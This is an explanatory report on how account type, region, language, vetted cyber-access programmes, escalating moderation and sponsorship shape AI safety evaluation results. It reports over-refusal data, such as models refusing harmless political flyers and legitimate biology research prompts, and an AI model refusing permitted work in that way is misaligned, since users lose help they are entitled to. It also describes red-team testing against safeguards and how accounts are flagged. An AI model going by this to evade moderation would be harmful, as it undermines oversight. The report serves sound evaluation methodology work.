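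The researchers tested the chat websites with web search on, so these rates do not carry over to the companies' APIs. They found that Qwen's website returned error 400 for a blocked question, while DeepSeek's and Kimi's returned the success code 200 with a label for the block, as Anthropic's API does.

The language of a question can change what counts as a correct answer. If someone asks in Spanish how to contest an eviction and gives no country, the model may assume Spanish or Mexican law. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) audits such assumptions in seven models from the US and China, some run locally and others through official APIs. Because providers may add hidden instructions or filters, it draws conclusions only about the behaviour users encounter, not about the weights. To compare a model's legal knowledge across languages, an evaluator should name the country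 in the question.

### DeepSeek's API and a local copy

Lipphardt and colleagues tested the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 both through DeepSeek's API and as a copy on their own server. According to the paper's results section, the two differed as follows:

| | Hosted API | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft moderation | 26.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard moderation | 3.5% | 4.0% |

In the abstract and conclusion, however, Lipphardt and colleagues report that the local copy moderated more. The results section is more likely to be right, because it gives both rates, and the instructions for checking the study also give the hosted model the higher rate, although they put it at 26.3%. A reader who relied on the abstract would conclude that DeepSeek's service makes the model less cautious, but the detailed results suggest the opposite.

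The gap was much larger on some subjects. On statements about religion in China, the hosted model moderated 41.4% of answers and the local copy about 24%. Neither missing models nor a different choice of model can explain this difference, though the two tests may have used different sets of statements.

Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the hosted API may have extra safety layers. A filter that removes whole answers should have increased hard moderation, but hard moderation was slightly lower on the API. A hidden system prompt that makes the model more guarded would fit the results better. Differences in default settings or serving software could also contribute, since the researchers used each version's defaults, which may not have matched. To separate these causes, an evaluator would have to run the local copy with the API's settings and give both versions the same statements several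 times.

The comparison cannot show whether processing in China caused the difference, because the local and hosted copies differed in operator, software and possibly settings as well as location.

### The country in the question

A model may also treat a question differently depending on which country it mentions, even if the request origin, processing region and language stay the same. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) measures this. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its funding from a trust that Meta pays into, but Meta had no role in the research.

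In March 2026, the Board tested ten models with English prompts from an Australian internet address. It accessed the models through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, on computers mainly in the US, and switched off the adjustable content filters. The prompts included requests for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about a leader or government. Five of the ten places in the study, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

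The researchers repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 answers. They excluded another 476 requests that failed for technical reasons instead of counting them as refusals. Two reviewers independently labelled each answer in a separate sample of 390, and the automatic classifier agreed with the human labels 97% of the time.

On average, the models refused 34% of requests for a flyer or limerick about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Ten places are a small sample, and Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protections for speech.

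The models behind this average also differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of these requests about restrictive places and 16% of those about permissive ones. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% and 1%, respectively. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in either group. A separate table about Taiwan shows refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, but the table's model labels seem to be in the wrong order, since the rows for the two Gemini models match the DeepSeek results in the main text.

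The difference did not appear in every kind of request. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion about leaders 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive places, so an evaluator who tested only opinions would have found no difference in refusals. Models refused 92% of requests to justify or satirise violence for restrictive places and 94% for permissive ones.

These results do not show that models treat users in restrictive countries differently, because the Oversight Board did not vary the user's location or language. It also could not determine whether the pattern came from training data, later training or deliberate company policy. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro refused to make a flyer criticising the King of Thailand and cited Thai law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. If the same refusal had appeared in a test from Bangkok, an evaluator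 could easily have blamed a local filter.

If an evaluator asks about Thai politics in Thai from Thailand, and about British politics in English from the UK, the request's origin, language and subject all change at once. To find out whether sending the request from Thailand matters, the evaluator has to send the same question about the Thai king from both countries, in the same language and to the same endpoint.

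## Account type and account history

Two people can send the same question from the same city to the same endpoint and still meet different filters, because providers treat accounts differently. Some of these differences exist before a test begins, such as the account's plan or a special permission. Others depend on what the account has already sent, including earlier questions in the same test. Most of the evidence comes from the providers themselves:

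| Account condition | Evidence that it affects the service |
|---|---|
| Plan | Providers document it |
| Identity verification | Providers document it as a condition of access |
| Vetted access with fewer restrictions | Providers document it and have measured some effects |
| Filters that the customer can adjust | Providers document them |
| Estimated age | OpenAI and Anthropic document it |
| Extra checks, stricter filters or suspension after repeated flags | Providers document them, mostly without thresholds |
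| A hidden flag that stops even harmless prompts | Users suspect it |

### Plans, permissions and identity checks

Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved security professionals use their models with fewer cybersecurity blocks, but who can apply depends on their account plan. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, free accounts are not eligible, and individuals on paid plans can get only the lowest tier, Defense Access, for work such as malware analysis. Only Enterprise or API organisations can get the two higher tiers, which cover authorised attacks on computer systems and tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

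Anthropic's approval for penetration testing covers only part of a company. Anthropic lifted its default blocks on basic penetration testing for one organisation ID and required a separate application for any other, according to *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a recipient published. Anthropic's current rules also require an API administrator to turn on the permission for a specific workspace other than the default one. Two colleagues at an approved company could therefore get different results from the same hacking test.

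An organisation can also lose this permission during a test. Anthropic allows each organisation up to 75 users in its Red Team tier, including every administrator. If an organisation adds a 76th, all its workspaces lose access under the programme until it is back within the limit. Its harness may also need a new way to log in, because the two higher tiers already prohibit API keys and Defense Access will do so from December 15, 2026.

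Cloud customers can adjust some filters themselves, as the Oversight Board did on Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Coding tools can add further settings. Tech Dev Notes' *Cyber Safeguards* (2026), a copy of documentation for the coding tool Cursor, describes a setting that, with Anthropic's approval, lets one group within an Enterprise customer use eligible Claude models without cyber safeguards. A colleague in another group would still have the safeguards.

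OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes system-level cyber safeguards from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gives access to specialised cybersecurity models. An approved user can request Sol under its ordinary name, `gpt-5.6-sol`, so the name in the log does not show which filters applied. In OpenAI's current interface, the request field `access_programs.cyber` selects the programme, and the harness should save it along with the project. OpenAI also tells users to create a new key or refresh their credentials after an administrator changes the permission, because the change may not apply to a harness that keeps its old key.

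OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced cybersecurity requests, such as requests to bypass a login, that each model completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

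Only the first two rows compare the same model under different permissions. Removing the filters added half a percentage point, because Sol itself refused almost everything the filters would have stopped. The 95% figure, which Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports, belongs to a model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, so it does not measure the effect of vetted access on an existing model.

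Daybreak Blue could make a much larger difference than half a point on milder requests, because Sol would answer many of them if a filter let them through, but OpenAI published no such comparison. The filters had a far larger effect in Anthropic's hacking tests, where they kept Fable 5 from making any progress. An evaluator therefore cannot predict the effect of vetted access from a description of the programme.

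Identity verification matters mainly because these programmes require it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks individuals for a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for a business registration number as well. Anthropic may also request verification during routine checks. OpenAI may disable an account if its holder does not complete a required identity or age check, so failing to answer an email about one could stop a test.

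Verified users can lose their permission too. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process, and required them to apply again. In a forum post, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user describes losing approval in July 2026 because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. An evaluator should check the permission at the start and end of a test.

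### Estimated age

On the ChatGPT website, OpenAI can also treat an account differently depending on how old it thinks the user is. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate draws on signals such as the general topics of conversation, the times of day the person uses ChatGPT, and the age of the account. If the system predicts that a user may be under 18, it can move the account to a version for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult date of birth. That version may reduce content such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and unhealthy dieting advice.

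OpenAI's estimate of a user's age can change over time, so an account could be reclassified from adult to teenager during a test. An evaluator who enters hundreds of questions that a teenager might ask could plausibly cause this. OpenAI sends an email when it reclassifies an account, and an adult can reverse the change by verifying their age, after which OpenAI stops estimating it. OpenAI acknowledges that the system makes mistakes but gives no error rate.

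A related setting, which reduces sensitive content in ChatGPT, can change answers on the same topics. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, teenagers cannot switch it off themselves while teen protections apply. Anthropic allows only adults to use its consumer product. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, it disables an account that shows signs of belonging to a minor and restores it if the user passes an age check. Mistaking an adult tester for a minor can therefore make ChatGPT more cautious, but it would interrupt a test of Claude.

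### Treatment after repeated flags

Safety tests often include requests for malware, weapons or ways around safeguards. A long series of these requests may look like an attack to an automated monitor. Providers describe several ways they respond to suspected attacks.

Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which make the company's detection models more sensitive. Anthropic may apply them to users who repeatedly violate its policies and remove them after a period with few or no violations. A prompt that passed on Monday could therefore be blocked on Wednesday, even if the model and other users' filters had not changed. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on violations across the whole account, so one researcher's prompts can contribute to a warning that affects a colleague's test.

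OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company restricts access to GPT-5 in stages. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. It may also delay a user's streamed replies while it checks them, or block that user completely.

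OpenAI identifies individual users by a `safety_identifier`, a stable code that the customer attaches to each person's requests. For the specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation that sends no such codes. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A research group should give each researcher a code so that one hacking study is less likely to stop everyone's work. Changing codes to escape a block would defeat their purpose.

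OpenAI has applied extra checks to every request from some accounts. According to an earlier help page, these checks applied only to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and OpenAI planned to combine activity in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. New risky requests could prolong the checks. A later version of the page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes checks on individual requests but omits the passage about accounts. OpenAI may have ended the practice or only stopped describing it. In early 2026, OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in Codex in most cases.

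Users also suspect restrictions that no provider has confirmed. In the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, one person posted a log from August 2025 in which OpenAI's API returned error 400 to the single word "Hello". Another user compared this to earlier cases in which o1-preview seemed to reject almost anything from certain organisations. Either a flag on the organisation or a fault in the filter would explain the error. Such cases are a reason for evaluators to include prompts that no reasonable filter would stop.

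### How a test can change its own results

If harmful prompts make the filter stricter, the block rate rises over the course of a test. It can also rise under an unchanging filter if the test starts with mild requests and ends with severe ones, as tests grouped by difficulty may do. Randomizing the order removes this second explanation, because each part of the test should then contain a similar mix of mild and severe requests.

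Harmless control prompts give a second check. The evaluator chooses a fixed set and repeats it at regular intervals, each time in a new conversation. Suppose a test has 400 harmful prompts in random order. In every quarter of the test, the harness also sends the same 20 harmless questions on nearby subjects, such as how vaccines work, and the same 20 sums. Invented results might look like this:

| Part of the test | Harmful prompts blocked, of 100 | Nearby harmless questions blocked, of 20 | Sums blocked, of 20 |
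|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Second quarter | 43 | 2 | 0 |
| Third quarter | 61 | 7 | 0 |
| Last quarter | 68 | 9 | 0 |

The service blocked 53% of the harmful prompts overall, but 40% in the first quarter of the test and 68% in the last. The first-quarter rate is a better estimate than the overall rate for an account with no recent flags, and the last-quarter rate is better for an account that has just sent hundreds of harmful requests.

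Judging by the harmless questions, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the one question blocked in the first quarter was blocked again in the last, along with eight that had got through before. If the filter had not changed, each of those eight was equally likely to switch in either direction, so the chance that all eight would switch in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or one in 128.

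The two kinds of control reveal different changes. A more sensitive filter will probably still let sums through, so an evaluator who used only sums would see nothing wrong in this example. Account-wide checks, by contrast, can delay even a sum. The log may point to the cause:

| Change to the account | Likely sign in the log |
|---|---|
| More sensitive filter | More blocks, first on harmless questions close to the forbidden subject |
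| Extra checks on every request | Longer waits for all prompts, including sums, and perhaps more timeouts |
| Redirection to another model | A new model name, often with no error |
| Suspension from a model | Errors on every request after a certain point, such as OpenAI's `cyber_policy` |

If a harness records blocked requests as formatting errors, a rise in blocks can go unnoticed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek often returned error 400 with the type `invalid_request_error` when it refused correctly formatted requests.

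Controls also need a baseline from before the harmful prompts begin, because some models refuse harmless requests from the start. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared models on identical biology prompts, and three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. Across all the prompts, including riskier ones, refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. A control that the model always refuses cannot show that the filter has become stricter, so the evaluator should replace it.

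Even good controls cannot show that the account caused the change, because the provider may have tightened the filter for everyone that afternoon. The evaluator could distinguish the two explanations by sending only the controls from a second account at the same times, though one pair of accounts may differ for other reasons. The evaluator can also stop sending harmful prompts and repeat the controls some weeks later. Anthropic describes its stricter filters as temporary, so a return to the first quarter's results would support the view that the account caused the change.

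This effect can also distort a comparison of models. If an evaluator sends 400 harmful prompts to one model and then to another from the same account, the first test may trigger a stricter filter for the second. The service would then block more requests to the second model, making it look safer. Sending both models' prompts in one random order gives them the same account history on average.

### What to record about the account

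Outsiders cannot see a provider's internal risk rating for an account, so the record has to cover the things that may influence it:

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Plan | The plan's name at the start and end of the test |
| Verification | Whether the holder verified as an individual or a business, when, and the age category shown |
| Special permissions | Programme, tier, and the organisation, project or workspace it covers |
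| Adjustable filters | Every setting that differs from the default |
| Age of account | The date when the holder opened it |
| Earlier use | Rough number and subjects of earlier requests, especially harmful test prompts, including colleagues' requests |
| Warnings | Each warning, restriction and appeal, with its date and time |
| Memory | Whether memory was on, and any stored conversations or custom instructions |
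| User code | Whether the harness sent a `safety_identifier`, and whether it stayed the same |

Published results do not need to identify the account. A description such as "a two-year-old API account that sent about 3,000 harmful prompts in the previous month" is far more informative than an organisation number.

### Suspension and protection for evaluators

Using a new account for every run would give each run the same short account history, but opening many accounts may break a provider's terms. OpenAI asks its API customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and it may close accounts for circumventing security controls or improperly sharing accounts or keys. An evaluator who needs several accounts should ask the provider for written permission.

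Testing from a single account is risky because the provider may close it. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safeguards among its reasons for a warning, and continued violations can lead to permanent closure. Many safety tests consist of such attempts. Some warnings may be mistaken. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a user reports receiving one after ordinary work on web pages, but the report is unconfirmed.

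According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. If the last two counts cover the same cases, about 3% of appeals succeeded, which suggests that an evaluator should not count on getting a banned account back. This rate does not show how many bans were wrong, because most banned users did not appeal and Anthropic judged the appeals itself.

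The harness should therefore save every response outside the account as it arrives. If the prompts run in random order and a suspension ends the test after 250 of 400, those 250 are a random sample of the whole, although the service may have changed while the evaluator was running them. The evaluator should report the other 150 as missing, since counting them as blocked would make the model look safer.

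In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that companies should reduce this risk by offering two protections for good-faith, public-interest research. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from moderation or suspension. Longpre and colleagues want both because a company that promises not to sue could still close an account or limit how many requests it can send. In a version for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that the fear of losing an account may deter people who depend on it for other research.

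More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection in March 2024, according to FAS, a US science policy organisation. At the time, Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing of its API, while Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a security researcher was acting in good faith, according to a summary republished by The Digital Insider. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that researchers had to wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk their accounts.

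An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so the proposals attach conditions to the protection they offer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rejects blanket immunity and would protect only testing under disclosed rules, with researchers able to show afterwards that they had followed them. During the test, the provider would still have difficulty telling an honest evaluator from an attacker, because both may send identical prompts. Registering the account and test dates in advance would help, but the provider would then also know which traffic to treat carefully.

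Providers have mostly responded with vetted access. OpenAI concedes in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that its restrictions "have historically created friction for good-faith work". It argues that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a defender or an attacker, so it needs to know who is asking. Anthropic gives similar reasons for rejecting some applicants, including doubts about their identity, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and who their end customers are.

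These are reasonable grounds for controlling access to dangerous capabilities, but vetted access does not suit every evaluator. Anthropic defines approved internal use as security work on an organisation's own systems, plus independent bug-bounty research, so someone running a public hacking benchmark should ask whether the benchmark qualifies. Anthropic can also withdraw permission at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Most importantly, a vetted account has different filters, so its results cannot show how the model responds to public users.

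A test of the public service needs a narrower promise, in which the provider keeps its ordinary filters on but agrees not to close the account over the agreed prompts. This requires no new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies can publish testing permissions and commit by contract not to retaliate. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, has published a standard framework that companies can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. CyberScoop describes the US Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research as a precedent, but that policy covers only criminal charges, so a written commitment to keep the account open would be more useful to an evaluator halfway through a test.

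## Who paid for the requests

Providers also treat accounts differently according to how their users pay. An evaluator may spend their own money, use a free allowance, or accept credits from the company whose product they are testing. Credits are tempting because tests can be expensive. Artificial Analysis put the cost of running Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in its index, at about $2,200. Research grants from Anthropic and OpenAI are usually no more than $1,000, which would cover less than half of that.

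The source of the credits could change the service, tell the provider who is testing, or influence what the evaluator tests and publishes. Providers document many differences in the service, and in some well-known cases, funding or private access cast doubt on published results. No one has published a measurement of whether the source of credits affects moderation.

| Credit source | Terms to check |
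|---|---|
| Evaluator's own money | Rate limit and monthly spending cap |
| Free tier or trial credit | Daily limits, models left out, and whether the provider may use the prompts |
| Research grant from a developer | Expiry date, permitted models, and whether the usual policies apply |
| Credits from a gateway | Which providers the credits cover, and the gateway's role in the study |
| Pre-release access | Version and safeguards tested, confidentiality terms, and review before publication |

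### Limits on free and paid accounts

OpenRouter limits users who have bought less than $10 of credits to 50 requests a day on its free models, and failed attempts count towards the limit. Epoch AI's provider comparison used four runs of GPQA-Diamond, or 792 requests, for each model and provider. At 50 requests a day, each set of four runs would take 16 days even without errors. A user who has ever bought $10 of credits gets 1,000 requests a day and could finish in one day. The model or filter is more likely to change during the slower test.

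According to OpenRouter's *Pricing*, the free plan also lacks the options to choose preferred providers or to keep requests within the US or EU. An evaluator on that plan may therefore be unable to attribute a score to one provider. The gateway's `is_free_tier` field shows whether a user has ever paid for credits, and the harness can save it with the results.

Google gives new Gemini API accounts a free tier with certain models and lower rate limits. Google's *Billing* lists monthly spending caps of $250 for the first paid tier and $2,000 for the second, and an account moves up as it gets older and spends more. If an account reaches its cap, Google suspends the service for every linked project until the next billing month. A test that cost $2,200 would stop partway on either tier, and a harness that didn't handle the resulting errors could record the remaining questions as wrong answers.

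Credits don't necessarily bring higher rate limits. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, grant holders on the free tier must register a payment card before they can request a higher limit, although the credits still cover the cost. Some credits don't cover the model at all. Since March 2026, Google has excluded the Gemini API from the $300 trial credit it gives new cloud customers.

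Evaluators can't freely pool OpenAI credits because OpenAI's *Service credit terms* prohibit gifts and transfers. OpenAI may suspend an account that attempts one, so a research group that accepts another group's leftover credits could have its account suspended halfway through a test.

### Free use in exchange for data

Some free access requires letting the provider use the test questions. Google states in its pricing table that it uses free-tier data, but not paid-tier data, to improve its products. By default, OpenAI does not train on API traffic, but it offers some customers free daily tokens if they share their prompts and answers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the offer covers up to a million tokens a day on larger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and up to ten million on smaller ones. Customers with little past spending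 get a quarter of these amounts. OpenAI also processes up to seven shared evaluations a week for free.

A customer who exceeds the daily allowance pays the normal price, so reaching the limit doesn't have to interrupt a test. The larger risk is to later scores. OpenAI may use shared data when training future models, and a model trained on a private question set could do better on it without being more capable. The evaluator who accepted the free tokens would see nothing unusual, but another evaluator could get an inflated score from the next model a year later. Evaluators can avoid this by turning data sharing off and paying for the requests.

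Gateways also offer free previews of unreleased models. OpenRouter's *Stealth* lists Crouton Alpha, a free model from November 2026 whose developer chose to stay anonymous. The developer is allowed to keep prompts and answers but not to train on them. Anyone can test the model, but outsiders can't attribute its score to a developer.

### Whether the provider recognises the evaluator

Researchers who apply for research credits tell the provider who is behind the account and what they plan to study, but they do not normally get special treatment. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, grant holders get only the standard models, and Anthropic enforces its usage policy against them as against anyone else. OpenAI also limits its grants to publicly available models and keeps its policies in force.

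Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask for an exemption from the usage policy. If Anthropic approves it, their account will be "appropriately labeled". Anthropic can therefore mark an evaluator's account and treat it differently, but the exemption depends on the collaboration and a separate approval, so a researcher could have one while paying full price.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, gets access that ordinary customers do not. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). Its account of its security also mentions models with safeguards disabled and models with "special settings enabled for METR" (METR, 2026). This access can be essential for measuring dangerous capabilities, but it also means that some of METR's results are for models the public cannot use.

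No one has published a test of whether credits alone change how a provider moderates, which would require sending the same prompts from accounts that differ only in who paid. A provider that recognised an evaluator could relax its filters or prioritise the account's requests, and the evaluator might not notice. But nothing in the published terms for research grants suggests that providers do this, and the documented differences in access come from special permissions.

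Free credits can also hide someone else's use of an account. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because it had no bill to check and was accustomed to rate-limit errors from its own large tests. The key also had no spending limit. A thief's requests could cause access failures in a genuine test and add to the account's history of flags. Evaluators with free credits should compare the provider's daily token count with their own logs.

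### Who controls what is published

Epoch AI disclosed that OpenRouter had sponsored the credits for the experiments on its platform. Epoch AI said it "maintained full editorial control over the output". The article partly supports this, because it includes results unwelcome to the sponsor, such as rate-limit errors and a faulty reasoning setting on requests sent through OpenRouter. The credits may still have affected which providers were convenient to test.

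Artificial Analysis disclosed that it had "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation" of Fable 5, and used the same wording for Fable 5.1 in September. This disclosure shows that Anthropic knew who was testing and arranged the access. In the June announcement, Artificial Analysis gave the cost of running Humanity's Last Exam but did not say who had paid or whether Anthropic could comment on the results before publication.

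METR disclosed more. Its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation included a note that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. After an earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Sato wrote that the redactions did not affect the conclusions. Readers can't verify that, but they know what kind of material is missing.

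METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has acknowledged that it is "not immune from conflicting incentives", citing this free access as an example. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report might reasonably worry about getting early access to the next model, even if the company never threatens to withhold it.

A simple remedy is for evaluators to label their relationship with each model's developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models "Partnership" and those of DeepSeek's and Qwen's models "No company involvement". The labels show readers that METR did not access all the models on the same terms.

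The label should reflect the access the evaluator actually had, because this may be less than the company announced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

Providers usually exercise less control over ordinary API research. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API and asks researchers to report any security problems they find. The policy does not require prior approval.

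### FrontierMath's undisclosed funding

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI assembled in 2024. Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2% of them before OpenAI presented o3, which solved just over 25%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and its contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until around the launch of o3.

Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on December 20, 2024, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A contractor complained there that mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not know about the connection. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. OpenAI also had access to much, but not all, of the dataset.

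A reader who knew only that the problems were unpublished would naturally assume that no AI developer had seen them. If the funding and data access had been disclosed, that reader could have asked how o3 did on the problems OpenAI did not have. The funding and access do not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that the score was wrong.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also gain from private access to an evaluation. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Google tested ten private versions and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by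 academic labs and concluded that the organisers had told only some developers about the option.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is the sum of the model's true level and a random error, which depends on who happened to vote and on what. The highest score is likely to be one with a lucky error. In symbols, if *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ are the scores of *n* equally good versions, then

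E[max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)] > E[*s*₁],

where E is the average over many repetitions, *n* is at least two, and the scores vary at random.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between the two scores on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the gap is ordinary variation, but a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the other. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with independent errors of that size, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average, assuming the margins are 95% intervals.

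Real versions differ in quality, which makes private testing more valuable. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. It is unclear how much companies gain in practice. Singh and colleagues did not have the final scores of Meta's private versions, and the figures they give for their simulation are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the detailed text.

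Private tests also give a developer more of the public's questions to train on. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also warn that the version of a model on the leaderboard may differ from the one available through the public API.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. This conflict of interest is a reason to look closely at which criticisms they chose to make, but it does not explain why one model got two different scores. They recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Other evaluators who let developers try several versions before publication should also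 report how many each developer tried.

### A disclosure and a cheap check

A useful disclosure names the source of the credits, any special treatment, and the sponsor's control over the work. An invented example might read:

> Developer D gave the evaluators $1,000 in research credits and knew which account they used. D did not choose the tests, change the account's filters, train on the prompts or review the results before publication. On a random sample of 100 questions, the model got 85 right on this account and 84 on an ordinary account the evaluators paid for.

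An evaluator can check whether the account affected the scores by running a random sample of the questions on both the original account and an ordinary one, over the same days and with the same endpoint and settings. The ordinary account should have no special permissions or data-sharing offer and, if possible, a similar history. Rerunning a random tenth of a $2,200 exam would cost about $220.

Only questions that the model got right on one account and wrong on the other help to show a difference between the accounts. If the model in the example got four questions right only on the sponsored account and three only on the ordinary one, that would be no sign of an effect, though a sample this small could still miss a true gap of about six points. If the split were 12 to 3, the evaluator should investigate before publishing, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one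 time in 28.

The check is harder to interpret for a model tested before release, because the evaluator has to wait for the public version, and other things besides the account may have changed by then. For example, Fable 5's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 64.9 at launch to 62 in September. Anthropic had changed the safeguards in between, and Artificial Analysis may have revised its index, so the fall is not evidence that early access raised the first score.

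## Designing a test that isolates an access effect

Two accounts can get different results for reasons other than account type. The provider may have updated a filter between the runs, the first run may have affected the second, or the answers may have varied by chance. The evaluator has to plan for all of these before sending the first request, because they are usually impossible to separate afterwards.

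### The procedure

Call the two access conditions A and B. They could be two regions, two account types or any other pair.

1. Choose one condition to vary, and keep everything else the same, including the endpoint, dated model name, prompts and settings.
2. Before seeing any results, decide what to count, how many prompts to send, and how small a difference would still matter.
3. Send each prompt under A and B within seconds of each other, each time in a new conversation.
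4. Shuffle the prompts, and toss a coin for each one to decide whether A or B goes first.
5. Mix in harmless control prompts, some on nearby subjects and some on unrelated ones such as sums.
6. Include a repeat run by sending every prompt under A a second time, and under B too if the budget allows.
7. If one request in a pair fails for a technical reason, resend both, and report the number of failures under each condition.
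8. If people or models have to judge the answers, hide which condition produced each one.

The third and fourth steps do most to rule out other explanations. If the provider changes its filter halfway through the test, the change affects A and B about equally. If an earlier request makes the service more likely to flag the next, the coin tosses spread that disadvantage over both conditions.

### Changes during the test

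*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses simultaneous pairs of requests to check whether API resellers deliver the reasoning effort that customers pay for. The method, SWAP, sends a reseller the same puzzle twice, once at high effort and once at low effort, in random order. Each request carries a random identifier so that the reseller cannot return a stored answer. If the reseller runs both requests at the same effort, the "high" answer is equally likely to be better or worse than the "low" one. If the "high" answer is better much more often than worse, the reseller must have treated the two requests differently.

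The researchers could have compared the reseller's answers with answers collected earlier from the developer. They decided against this because the advantage of high effort changed from one date to another, even on a channel that forwarded every request unchanged. The table gives that advantage in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model | October 24 | November 10 | November 11 | November 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
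| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 | 20 | 27 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18 | 23 | 17 | 20 |

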